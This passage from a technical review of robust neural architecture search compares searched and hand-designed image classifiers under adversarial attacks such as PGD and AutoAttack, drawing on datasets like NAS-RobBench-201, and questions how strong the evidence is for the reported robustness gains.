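For the two images above, the limit is 4 whichever labels they have, so the simplification discards the information about classes. Substituting this limit into the theorem turns the first term into $L/\sqrt{\tilde\lambda}$. The number of images cancels, and the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the average of the diagonal entries, which doesn't grow with the dataset, so more data can't make this term small. With three layers and an eigenvalue of 1, the simplified bound allows an error of 300%. An eigenvalue might still rank architectures correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because an architecture with a smaller bound can have a higher actual error.

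Wu and colleagues tested the idea on their 6,466 architectures. Kernel scores computed on adversarial examples correlated notably better with accuracy after adversarial training than scores computed on clean images, and the correlation was stronger for accuracy under larger perturbations. Leaving out the attack, as Feng and colleagues do, may therefore discard useful information. However, Wu and colleagues estimated the smallest eigenvalue with the Frobenius norm, which depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, so their test doesn't check the theorem itself.

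The theorem also makes the sign reversal in Feng and colleagues' score harder to justify. A larger smallest eigenvalue on adversarial examples lowers Wu and colleagues' bound, while the score penalises what is supposed to be the smallest eigenvalue on clean images. The theorem and the score can both be right only if the two eigenvalues tend to be negatively correlated across architectures. Researchers could check this by computing both eigenvalues for a few hundred untrained networks.

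## Comparison with random architectures and with standard search

Two baselines for a robust search take little compute: drawing architectures at random from the same search space, and running an ordinary search for clean accuracy. A paper can easily leave out both and compare its network with ResNet-18 instead.

### What each control tests

Random sampling is the right control for the search strategy, because much of a searched network's quality comes from the design of the search space. Every network in the DARTS search space stacks 20 cells, gives each node two inputs and uses operations already known to work well. If nearly all such networks become fairly robust after adversarial training, a searched one will too, even if the search did nothing useful. *On Adversarial Robustness*, by Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, cites a similar finding for clean accuracy, where a random cell from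 the DARTS search space did as well as a searched one.

A fair comparison gives random sampling the same computing time as the search. If a search takes as long as ten adversarial training runs, the baseline is the best of ten random networks. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

A robust search may beat random sampling only because it avoids networks that classify badly in general. Standard search, which optimizes for clean accuracy, would avoid those networks too, so any lead robust search has over it in the same space shows what the robustness term adds.

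### Two datasets that cover a whole search space

The NAS-Bench-201 search space is small enough for researchers to train every network in it. Its cell has four nodes and six edges, and each edge holds one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, skip or zero. That gives $5^6$ = 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are non-isomorphic.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tests all 6,466 networks, after ordinary training, against FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack at several perturbation bounds. Feng and colleagues note that the networks' accuracy is close to zero under strong attacks.

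NAS-RobBench-201, a dataset by Wu and colleagues, covers the same architectures after adversarial training, with three random seeds each. Wu and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120 (120 ImageNet classes, with images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels), then attacked them with FGSM and PGD-20 at bounds of 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255. A search can look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training the candidate, so anyone can run hundreds of searches and compare the results with the best network in the space.

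Architecture strongly affects robustness in this space, with CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM ranging from about 40% to 70%. But the space also includes very poor networks, since the zero operation can remove most of a cell. Among networks with four of their six edges removed, the most robust has only 53% clean accuracy.

The next table gives the Spearman correlation between several measurements on CIFAR-10 and accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. All attacks use a bound of 8/255.

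| Measurement | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |

Standard search tries to maximise clean accuracy after ordinary training (second row). Across the whole space, that accuracy predicts robustness after adversarial training better than either measure of robustness after ordinary training does. The figure in the last row is probably low in part because of the near-zero accuracies that Feng and colleagues describe, since differences among such accuracies are mostly noise.

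A robust objective may still be useful despite these correlations, because poor networks inflate them and a search has to choose among the best networks. Suppose clean accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 6 points, and robust accuracy follows it with random deviations of 1 point. The correlation is then 0.99, but it falls to 0.71 among good networks whose clean accuracies vary by only 1 point. Wu and colleagues find that the clean and robust rankings agree closely among the weaker networks and less well among the best ones.

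Rankings also carry over well to other datasets and to most kinds of image corruption. Wu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at the highest severity. Accuracy under PGD had a correlation of at least 0.91 with accuracy on every corruption except reduced contrast, where the correlation was −0.57. Most of the differences between these networks therefore seem to come from general quality, which helps with clean, corrupted and attacked images.

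### Random search at an equal budget

To compare search algorithms, Wu and colleagues let each look up 150 networks, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Random search draws 150 networks and returns the best. Regularised evolution mutates good candidates and discards the oldest. Local search evaluates the neighbours of its current network, which differ from it in one operation, and moves to a better one. Each algorithm searched once for clean accuracy and once for accuracy under PGD at 8/255. (A third version, which used FGSM, gave almost the same results as the PGD version.)

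| Algorithm | Searched for | Clean | PGD-20 at 3/255 | PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | clean accuracy | 77.9% | 67.6% | 47.0% |
| Random search | PGD accuracy | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Regularised evolution | clean accuracy | 79.1% | 68.8% | 47.6% |
| Regularised evolution | PGD accuracy | 78.9% | 68.6% | 47.8% |
| Local search | clean accuracy | 79.6% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
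| Local search | PGD accuracy | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Most robust network in the space | – | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |

Random search finds a network within about a point of the most robust one. The best of 150 random draws from 6,466 networks ranks about 43rd on average, so dozens of networks must be nearly as robust as the best. Local search beats random search by a point at 8/255. Each average covers 100 runs, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and a good search strategy does help in this space.

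The robust objective adds much less: 0.1 points for random search, 0.2 for evolution and 0.3 for local search. Local search had little room to improve, because it came within 0.4 points of the most robust network when optimizing only clean accuracy.

The gain also depends on the bound. At 3/255, all three algorithms found slightly less robust networks when they searched for PGD accuracy than when they searched for clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that searching on robust accuracy finds more robust architectures, but their results support this only at 8/255, the bound used in the search.

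Even the gain at 8/255 may be partly due to chance. If a search picks the network with the highest recorded PGD accuracy and the comparison reports that same record, a lucky training run both helps the network get picked and raises its reported accuracy. When Ning and colleagues trained one architecture repeatedly, they found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points. If the noise is similar here, an average over three seeds still has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is as large as the gain. Searching on FGSM accuracy doesn't avoid the problem, because both accuracies are measured on the same trained weights.

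Gradient-based searches did far worse than random search. AdvRush found a network with 33.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 and 58.7% clean accuracy, while DARTS found one with 21.3% and 33.2%. The budgets were not equal, since each of these methods trains one supernet, whereas training 150 networks would take about 11 GPU-days without the existing dataset. But a small budget can't fully explain the gap, because NASWOT, a zero-cost proxy for clean accuracy, trains nothing during the search and still found a network with 47.1% accuracy under PGD-20.

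AdvRush is almost 12 points ahead of DARTS here, so its curvature penalty may have helped, but AdvRush still has the weaknesses of the search it modifies. Both searches may have filled the cell with skip connections, a known failure of DARTS. Good results in the DARTS search space don't guarantee that a method will work in another.

### Robust and standard searches under AutoAttack

The DARTS search space is too large to train every network in it, so most comparisons there use one network from each method. Feng and colleagues published the broadest set of AutoAttack results. The table below groups the networks by objective. GradNorm and SynFlow are zero-cost proxies for clean accuracy, and WsrNet is the network that WsrNAS found.

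| Network | Search objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | clean accuracy | 46.79% | 22.65% | 8.53% |
| P-DARTS | clean accuracy | 48.52% | 24.07% | 8.77% |
| GradNorm | clean accuracy | 46.69% | 25.58% | 9.25% |
| SynFlow | clean accuracy | 42.45% | 22.46% | 9.42% |
| RobNet-free | robustness | 48.56% | – | – |
| RACL | robustness | 48.59% | 22.92% | 8.99% |
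| DSRNA | robustness | 44.87% | 25.20% | 6.47% |
| WsrNet | robustness | 43.91% | 21.57% | 8.77% |
| CRoZe | robustness | 48.14% | 22.82% | 8.36% |
| Network of Feng and colleagues | robustness | 49.97% | 29.95% | 10.38% |

The CIFAR-10 column combines results from several groups. The figures for DARTS, P-DARTS and RobNet-free match those of Mok and colleagues exactly, so Feng and colleagues presumably copied them. They took the figures for GradNorm, SynFlow and CRoZe from Ha and colleagues. The column omits AdvRush, which scored 50.05% in Mok and colleagues' test, slightly higher than Feng and colleagues' network.

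P-DARTS is the most informative row because its search did not account for robustness. On CIFAR-10 it scores within 0.1 points of RobNet-free and RACL, 3.7 points above DSRNA, and 4.6 points above WsrNet. Size may explain some of the gap with DSRNA, which has 2.0 million parameters compared with 3.4 million for P-DARTS, but it can't explain much of the gap with WsrNet, which has 3.0 million.

Taken together, the earlier robust searches in this comparison also did no better than the standard ones on the other datasets. The four standard searches average 46.1% on CIFAR-10, 23.7% on CIFAR-100 and 9.0% on ImageNet. RACL, DSRNA, WsrNet and CRoZe, which all aimed for robustness, average 46.4%, 23.1% and 8.1%.

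The network of Feng and colleagues is the exception, leading the runner-up by 1.4, 4.4 and 1.0 points on the three datasets. However, on Tiny-ImageNet it reached only 15.72% under PGD-20, seven points below P-DARTS.

The robust proxy's CIFAR-10 lead also shrinks in the repeated searches. Its networks averaged 51.98% under PGD-20, compared with 51.53% for networks found with NASWOT, an ordinary proxy, which had a standard deviation of 0.89 points. On clean images the lead was two points, but NASWOT's standard deviation was 2.33 points. The small lead under attack makes the case for the robust proxy much weaker than the single-network table suggests.

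### The same networks with a different weight decay

Small leads should hold under reasonable changes to the final training. Mok and colleagues ran a test in which they changed only the weight decay, and the table gives their full results for CIFAR-10 under PGD-20.

| Network | Origin | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | designed by hand | 45.86% | 47.06% | +1.20 |
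| DenseNet-121 | designed by hand | 50.49% | 51.15% | +0.66 |
| DARTS | standard search | 50.45% | 53.14% | +2.69 |
| P-DARTS | standard search | 51.32% | 50.07% | −1.25 |
| RobNet-free | robust search | 52.09% | 50.38% | −1.71 |
| RACL | robust search | 50.62% | 52.75% | +2.13 |
| AdvRush | robust search | 53.07% | 54.61% | +1.54 |

Mok and colleagues write that every architecture gained from the larger weight decay, but P-DARTS and RobNet-free lost accuracy. AdvRush stayed first and ResNet-18 last, while the order of the other five mostly reversed, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6. RobNet-free led DARTS by 1.6 points at the smaller weight decay and trailed it by 2.8 at the larger one.

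This could mean that different architectures need different training settings, or that single training runs are noisy. Either way, the ranking of DARTS, P-DARTS, RACL and RobNet-free at one setting is weak evidence of which architecture is more robust. Excluding AdvRush, the robust searches average 0.5 points higher than the standard ones at the smaller weight decay and the same at the larger.

### Gains that recur across attacks and datasets

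Supporters of robust search can reasonably reply that AdvRush leads under every attack and on several datasets. A lead of a point or two in one test might be chance, but the same lead across many tests is harder to dismiss.

Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because every attack targets the same trained weights. In Wu and colleagues' dataset, the FGSM and PGD rankings have a correlation of 0.998. A network that happens to train well will score well under both. Testing with more attacks is still worthwhile, but it doesn't replace a second training run.

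Transfer attacks provide even weaker evidence for AdvRush. Mok and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the others. AdvRush had the highest accuracy in each case, but it led P-DARTS by only 0.1 to 1.0 points, compared with 1.9 points on clean images. The transferred examples therefore reduced AdvRush's accuracy more than P-DARTS's.

Results on other datasets are better evidence, because each one requires new training. Under PGD-20, AdvRush leads P-DARTS by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100, 1.6 on SVHN and 0.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. Chance differences in the final training are unlikely to put the same cell ahead four times, so the AdvRush cell is probably more robust than that P-DARTS cell. It is also larger, with 4.2 million parameters to P-DARTS's 3.4 million, which may be part of the reason.

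The size of the lead is less certain. Feng and colleagues report the same clean accuracy for P-DARTS on CIFAR-100, 58.41%, but 29.11% under PGD-20 instead of 25.83%. With that figure, AdvRush would lead by one point instead of four. On ImageNet, the largest dataset, they report 10.74% for AdvRush, which is level with two standard searches, SynFlow (10.73%) and GradNorm (10.71%), and 10.18% for P-DARTS.

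All these tests also reuse one cell from one search, so they can show that the cell is good, but not that AdvRush would reliably find another good one. Judging the method requires knowing how much its results vary between searches.

The following differences under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 give an idea of the noise.

| What changes | Evidence | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Final training | four runs each of two multi-shot networks | standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 |
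| Search, with plain DARTS | one network each from two searches | difference of 1.6 |
| Search, with NASWOT | repeated searches | standard deviation of 0.9 |
| Research group | the RACL cell in two later papers | difference of 1.6 |
| Weight decay | seven networks at two settings | average change of 1.6 |

Most of these differences are as large as the claimed gains. The groups' results also differ under AutoAttack, where Mok and colleagues reported 47.64% for RACL and Feng and colleagues reported 48.59%. That difference is larger than RACL's lead over P-DARTS in Feng and colleagues' paper.

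If results vary between searches with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, detecting a true gain of one point with 80% probability would take about 13 searches with each method. A gain of 1.5 points would take about six. These estimates are rough because the 0.9 figure comes from few runs. Most of the comparisons above use one network per method.

Papers usually report only their best architecture, which can make chance variation look like an improvement. With the same standard deviation, the best of five equally good networks will on average score one point above their mean. A paper that compares its best of five with a single DARTS network could therefore show a one-point gain even if its search had no advantage.

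AdvRush has better evidence than this because it was tested at five penalty strengths. All five networks scored between 52.70% and 53.67% under PGD-20. The three networks from standard searches that Mok and colleagues trained in the same way, two from DARTS and one from P-DARTS, scored between 50.45% and 52.03%. If the two groups were alike, all five AdvRush networks would outscore the other three only once in 56 times. However, the five may not be fully independent. If they shared a random seed, their searches were identical for the first 50 of 60 epochs. They are also larger than the standard networks. With the larger weight decay, the DARTS network that gained most from it scored 53.14%, which is within the AdvRush range.

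AdvRush probably has an advantage over DARTS in the DARTS search space, but a comparison of similarly sized networks from several independent searches could show that the advantage is close to zero.

### Random cells from the DARTS search space

Devaguptapu and colleagues tested whether a network's wiring can provide robustness without adversarial training. They sampled random cells from the DARTS search space, stacked 20 of them as usual and trained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. They repeated this four times, then attacked the networks with PGD-10 and AutoPGD (also called APGD) at a bound of 8/255.

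| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 97.03% | 7.09% | 6.10% |
| P-DARTS | 97.12% | 9.31% | 7.98% |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05% | 9.84% | 8.36% |
| Random cells (mean of four) | 95.57% | 14.47% | 12.56% |
| Ensemble of random cells (mean of four) | 93.77% | 21.68% | 20.78% |

Random cells were more robust on average than all three searched cells, and slightly less accurate on clean images. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from the search algorithms, not the search space. Four random networks are too few to establish this. Their accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 7% to 22%, which includes the accuracies of all three searched networks.

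The ensemble splits the 20 cells among several smaller networks and trains a small extra network to combine their outputs. It beats the best searched network by about 12 points under PGD, with much less variation between runs. But each smaller network is also shallower and gets only a share of the 600 training epochs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing cells at random.

The absolute scores also depend heavily on the experiment. After ordinary training, PC-DARTS scored 9.84% under PGD-10 here but 0.18% in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The correlation of only 0.382 in Wu and colleagues' dataset is another reason to keep these results separate from those for adversarially trained networks.

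For adversarial training, the best control would be a large sample of random DARTS cells given the same final training as the searched ones. Guo and colleagues came close with their 1,000 random cells, but they used a different set of operations and fine-tuned for only three epochs.

The 223 networks in Tiny-RobustBench are a better match, because they come from the DARTS search space and were adversarially trained with settings common in this field. Feng and colleagues used them to test zero-cost proxies, but they could also serve as a random baseline. If a network found by AdvRush or RACL, trained in the same way, scored higher than 220 of the 223, the search would have found something that a few random draws would miss. If it scored higher than only 150, the best of three random networks would usually beat it.

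## Which structures the searches favour

If robust networks have some structure in common, a designer could copy it without running a search. Several groups have looked for one by counting the connections and operations in their methods' top-ranked architectures. Some of these rankings come from fully trained networks and others from scores for untrained networks.

### Density in RobNet's sampled cells

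The best-known finding is that densely connected cells are more robust. Guo and colleagues based it on their 1,000 random cells, which had weights from an adversarially trained supernet and three epochs of fine-tuning. They define architecture density as

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i,j,k} \alpha_k^{(i,j)}}{|E|}$$

where $\alpha_k^{(i,j)}$ is 1 if operation $k$ (the convolution or the skip) is switched on between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $|E|$ is the number of possible edges. They describe $D$ as the share of edges that are connected, but the sum counts operations, so an edge with both a convolution and a skip counts twice. For $D$ to be a share, the denominator has to be the 28 switches instead of the 14 edges. A cell with seven convolutions and seven skips then has a density of 0.5.

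Robust accuracy rises with density in their plot. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish the 300 most robust cells from the 300 least robust using the 28 switches, and it labelled 98.7% of them correctly. Nearly all its weights were positive, so switching on almost any operation made a cell more likely to count as robust.

The 98.7% is training accuracy, because Guo and colleagues tested the classifier on the same 600 cells they trained it on. Overfitting can't explain this figure, since a linear classifier with 28 weights would get only about 60% of 600 random labels right. But leaving out the middle 400 cells made the task much easier. If the classifier's score and robust accuracy followed a joint normal distribution, 98.7% accuracy on the top and bottom 30% would correspond to about 89% for sorting all 1,000 cells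 into a better and a worse half.

### Density or size?

Every added convolution raises the density, but it also adds weights and computation. If each switch is on with probability one half, the correlation between density and the number of convolutions is 0.71. Robust accuracy could therefore depend only on the number of convolutions and still rise clearly with density. Another plot by Guo and colleagues shows robust accuracy rising steadily with the number of convolutions, and they acknowledge that larger networks of the same family tend to be more robust.

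Some sparse cells may also be broken. When the switches are set at random, about 8% of cells have a node that receives no input, so a quarter of the cell's output is empty. These cells would probably rank near the bottom, which would strengthen the correlation without showing that dense cells are better than moderately connected ones.

The best evidence that wiring affects robustness is in the classifier's weights. Half the switches control skips, which add no parameters. If nearly all 28 weights are positive, most of the skip weights must be too, so cells with more skips tended to be more robust than cells with the same convolutions and fewer skips. However, Guo and colleagues don't compare the sizes of the skip and convolution weights. Skips also help gradients reach the early layers, so they may have improved robustness mainly because the cells were fine-tuned for only three epochs.

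Parameter count also doesn't seem to fully explain the robustness of the fully trained RobNets. RobNet-large-v2, an enlarged version of RobNet-large, has nearly five times as many parameters, but its accuracy under PGD-20 is only 1.1 points higher (50.5% against 49.4%). RobNet-large has about the same lead over RobNet-small with only 1.6 times as many parameters. Extra convolutions inside the cell may be a better use of parameters than extra channels and cells, or the gains may diminish as networks grow.

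Guo and colleagues also point to two hand-designed networks. DenseNet-121, which has dense connections, scored 0.8 points higher under PGD-20 than WideResNet-28-10, which has five times as many parameters. But the two also differ in depth, width and whether they add or concatenate feature maps, so the dense connections are only one possible reason for the higher score.

### Convolutions between neighbouring nodes

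Guo and colleagues then studied where to place convolutions in a cell when their number is limited. For each of their small, medium and large budgets, they sampled 100 cells, measured robust accuracy and calculated the proportion of each cell's convolutions on direct edges (those between consecutive nodes).

In the small and medium groups, cells with a higher proportion of direct convolutions were more robust. The large group had no obvious pattern. Guo and colleagues suggest that dense connections matter more than placement in large cells, but a simpler explanation is that the proportion cannot vary much in these cells. Only four of the 14 edges are direct, and a cell with 12 or more convolutions has at most two edges without one, so the proportion must be between 17% and 33%.

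This finding separates wiring from size better than the density finding does. Moving a convolution from one edge to another in a normal cell doesn't change the number of parameters. If convolutions were placed at random, the expected proportion would be 4/14 however many there were, so the measure doesn't systematically favour larger cells. The separation is incomplete because the small group includes cells of every size up to six convolutions, and robust accuracy differed clearly between the three groups. Comparing only cells with the same number of convolutions would have removed the remaining differences in size.

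Direct convolutions may help because they make the cell deeper. Convolutions on the four direct edges form a chain, so a signal can pass through all four. If each convolution instead connects an input node to a different intermediate node, and all other edges carry skip connections or nothing, a signal passes through at most one convolution per cell.

### Why cells from DARTS searches can't test density

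A finished DARTS cell has eight operations because each of its four intermediate nodes keeps two inputs. A normal cell and a reduction cell together have 16. AdvRush, RACL and DSRNA select which connections and operations to keep, but not how many.

Mok and colleagues, citing Guo and colleagues, suggest that networks from the DARTS search space are more robust than hand-designed ones because their wiring is dense and complicated. But the two families of networks also differ in many other ways. Within the DARTS search space, the networks that Mok and colleagues trained all had the same number of connections, yet their accuracy under PGD-20 ranged from 46.2% to 53.7%, so density can't explain that range.

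They also measured each cell's width and depth, roughly how many nodes are side by side and how many are in sequence. Neither was clearly related to robustness. One AdvRush network and one network from a search that attacked the supernet have the same width and depth in both cells, yet they score 53.1% and 46.5%. Their operations are very different, however, with nine separable convolutions in the AdvRush network and one in the other.

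### Tests at a fixed size

To test whether density itself improves robustness, researchers would have to vary the number of connections while holding parameters or computation fixed. The number of weights in a convolution grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, so a cell with 12 convolutions and 36 channels is about as large as one with 6 convolutions and 51 channels. Training several such pairs adversarially would show whether the denser cell is still more robust. There seems to be no such test published in 2025 or 2026.

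*GRAPE* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks at the same or nearly the same number of FLOPs as a fixed ResNet-18, and reports their parameter counts separately. But it enlarges the hidden layers during training instead of changing how densely they connect.

Networks with the same FLOPs can have different numbers of parameters. When Mousavi and colleagues searched for ProARD students under a FLOPs limit, they found networks that were more accurate and more robust without using more computation. Those networks also had more parameters, and the researchers attribute the gains to the added capacity.

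*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) comes closest to a test at fixed size, though it uses networks with ordinary training. Among networks with the same parameter count, mean accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%, so size alone can't explain the differences. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density, because two cells with the same convolutions can differ both in where those convolutions are and in whether the other edges hold skips, pooling or nothing.

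The result may also not hold under adversarial training. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained the same 6,466 architectures and report that the best architectures and their operations differ notably between the two datasets.

Their dataset would make it easy to test the effect of density without new training. Researchers could group the cells by the number of 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions, which fixes the parameter count, then check whether cells with more skips and fewer empty edges are more robust. FLOPs would also stay nearly constant, because skips add almost no computation.

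*How does topology influence gradient propagation and model performance of deep networks* (2019) shows that density affects clean accuracy but isn't enough to predict it. A 31-layer network with a density of 0.3 was about as accurate as a 64-layer one with a density of 0.1, despite having far fewer parameters. But a 49-layer network with a density of 0.2 was more accurate than the 64-layer one, so the effect of density depends on depth. The same could be true of robust accuracy.

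### Which operations are common

Five studies report which operations appear in architectures they consider robust. The evidence is strongest for NAS-RobBench-201 and AdvRush, where every network had a full run of adversarial training.

| Study | Architectures | Evidence of robustness | Convolutions | Skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-RobBench-201 | best 10 of 6,466 | adversarial training | 3×3 on most edges | common on one edge |
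| AdvRush | 12 searched networks | adversarial training | mostly separable in the robust ones | 3 to 6 of 16 operations in the robust ones |
| RobNet | 1,000 random cells | three epochs of fine-tuning | more is better | more seems better |
| ARNAS | 40 searched architectures | chosen by the search | separable near the input, dilated near the output | few near the input, none near the output |
| Zero-cost proxy | top 100 of 1,000 | score before training | many | usually none |

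The clearest agreement is that convolutions are better than pooling. Wu and colleagues found that a 3×3 convolution was the best choice for most edges, although average pooling was available. Pooling was also rare in the robust networks of Mok and colleagues and in the cells that the zero-cost proxy ranked highest. RobNet adds no evidence on this point because its search space has no pooling.

This pattern has the same weakness as the density finding. Pooling has no weights, so replacing it with a convolution makes the network larger. A network with more pooling might be just as robust if it also had more channels, but none of the five studies tests this.

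### What AdvRush's networks have in common

Mok and colleagues compared the five AdvRush networks with P-DARTS and with six networks from searches that used attacks. All twelve went through the same adversarial training.

| Networks | Pooling | Skip | Separable | Dilated | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRush (five) | 0–2 | 4–6 | 7–10 | 1–3 | 3.7–4.2 | 52.7–53.7% |
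| P-DARTS | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 51.3% |
| FGSM from the start (two) | 4 | 3 | 1–2 | 7–8 | 2.9–3.0 | 48.4–48.8% |
| Other searches with attacks (four) | 1–6 | 4–7 | 0–1 | 3–11 | 2.1–2.3 | 46.2–46.8% |

(The published counts for P-DARTS add up to 15 operations instead of 16, presumably because of a misprint.)

Mok and colleagues conclude that robust networks have more separable convolutions and fewer operations without parameters (pooling and skips). The first claim fits the table well. The second is true of pooling but not of skips, since the AdvRush networks have more skips than P-DARTS and about as many as the four weakest networks.

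Separable convolutions also account for most of the differences in size. The four groups rank in the same order by parameter count as by robust accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether separable convolutions help for any reason other than their extra weights. Within the AdvRush group, the two smallest networks are the most robust, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

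Mok and colleagues also suggest that a greater variety of operations improves robustness. Their evidence is that the two networks from searches that used FGSM from the start perform, they say, comparably to some larger ones on a score that combines clean and robust accuracy. That is true only after ordinary training; after adversarial training, both score at least 2.6 points below every larger network. One of the four weakest networks also uses all five kinds of operation, more than any AdvRush network.

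### Different cells near the input and output

ARNAS uses one normal cell before the second reduction cell and another after it. In the 40 architectures that Ou and colleagues kept from their four searches, the cells near the input contained mostly separable convolutions, with a few dilated convolutions and skips. The cells near the output contained mostly dilated convolutions, with a few separable ones and no skips.

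These counts show only what the search tends to choose, because Ou and colleagues don't report training the 40 architectures separately. Architectures from the same run may resemble one another, so the effective sample size could be closer to 4 than to 40.

Dilated convolutions have fewer learnable parameters than separable ones, mainly because DARTS applies each separable convolution twice in a row, which gives it about twice as many weights as a dilated one of the same size. Ou and colleagues argue that having fewer parameters makes dilated convolutions more robust, because a perturbation then changes the output less. But having fewer weights doesn't limit how much an operation magnifies a perturbation, since that depends on the values of the weights. One network that Mok and colleagues trained has 11 dilated convolutions and no separable ones, and it scored only 46.4% under PGD-20.

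Dilated convolutions may instead be useful near the output because they cover a large area. After two reduction cells, a CIFAR-10 feature map is only 8×8. A 5×5 filter that skips every other position spans a 9×9 area, so it can combine information from nearly the whole map.

The ablation with trained networks gives only limited support for using two designs. In the table, A is the design ARNAS uses near the input, and R is the one it uses near the output. The channel ratios compare the three parts of the network that the reduction cells separate.

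| Cell order | Channel ratio | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-A-R | 1-2-2 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
| R-A-A | 1-2-2 | 81.71% | 52.51% |
| A-R-A | 1-2-2 | 80.36% | 50.74% |
| A-A-R | 1-2-4 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
| A-A-A | 1-2-4 | 83.16% | 51.82% |

With the usual 1-2-4 ratio, using a different cell near the output adds only 0.5 points under PGD-20. Changing the ratio to 1-2-2 adds another 3.5 points. The other cell orders do much worse at 1-2-2, which suggests that position matters. But the ablation has no A-A-A network with a 1-2-2 ratio, so it doesn't show whether two cell designs are better than one at that ratio.

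The gain from fewer channels near the output has some independent support. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that reducing the width or depth of the deeper layers, up to a limit, improves adversarial robustness, and that more parameters don't always help. A designer may therefore learn more from ARNAS's channel ratio than from its choice of convolutions.

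### Conflicting evidence on skip connections

Feng and colleagues' zero-cost proxy favours cells without skip connections, but they acknowledge that this ranking may be wrong, so it is weak evidence against using skip connections.

The proxy's counts for convolutions are also weak evidence that every type contributes to robustness, though Feng and colleagues interpret them that way. For each type, the number of top-100 cells first rises and then falls as the number of those convolutions per cell increases. Choosing operations at random would produce the same shape, with about 29 cells in 100 having no 3×3 separable convolution, 39 having one and 23 having two. The counts for skips and pooling do differ from the random pattern, because they fall from the start.

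Ou and colleagues leave skip connections out of their explanation of the ARNAS cells because, they argue, skips speed up training without improving what the architecture can learn. That distinction matters for understanding why a structure works, but anyone who plans to train the network adversarially can still benefit from a connection that makes the training more effective.

The best evidence that skips can help comes from the ten most robust architectures in NAS-RobBench-201. Most of their edges have a 3×3 convolution, but edge 4 usually has a skip. In the benchmark's usual numbering, that edge joins the cell's input directly to its output, so the skip forms a residual connection around the convolutions. The dataset also includes the larger cells that have a convolution on this edge, so the skip's advantage can't come from extra parameters.

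## Comparison with hand-designed networks

Guo and colleagues first made the case for robust search by comparing RobNet with hand-designed networks. They gave all the networks the same PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with PGD-100 at a bound of 8/255.

| Network | Origin | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | designed by hand | 14.7 | 77.38% | 44.38% |
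| ResNet-18 | designed by hand | 11.2 | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| ResNet-50 | designed by hand | 23.5 | 79.15% | 45.35% |
| MobileNetV2 | designed by hand | 2.3 | 76.79% | 45.50% |
| ResNeXt-29 | designed by hand | 9.1 | 81.86% | 46.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | designed by hand | 36.5 | 86.43% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | designed by hand | 7.0 | 82.72% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | robust search | 33.4 | 85.69% | 50.26% |
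| RobNet-free | robust search | 5.5 | 82.79% | 52.57% |

RobNet-free scored 5.1 points higher than DenseNet-121 and 5.7 points higher than WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, each ten times the basic width). On ImageNet, at a perturbation bound of 4/255, RobNet-large scored 37.14% with 12.8 million parameters, while ResNet-152 scored 35.99% with 58.2 million.

RobNet's leads over DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 are both less secure than they look. When Mok and colleagues trained RobNet-free and DenseNet-121 themselves, RobNet-free was only 1.2 points ahead under PGD-100 and 1.1 under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, RobNet-large leads ResNet-152 by 1.2 points under PGD-100 but by 0.2 under PGD-10. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowers ResNet-152's accuracy by a full point and RobNet-large's by only 0.02 points. PGD may already find nearly every weakness in RobNet-large within ten steps, or it may get stuck. Testing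 with AutoAttack would help to tell which.

A weak attack can reverse a comparison with a hand-designed network. Ou and colleagues list ABanditNAS-10, which came from another robust search, at 50.51% accuracy under PGD-20, almost five points above ResNet-18. But under AutoAttack, ABanditNAS-10 scores 16.03% and ResNet-18 scores 43.22%.

The hand-designed networks in the RobNet comparison all score within 3.1 points of each other, even though their parameter counts differ by up to a factor of 16. Something in the training may have limited the larger networks' scores.

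### Robust overfitting

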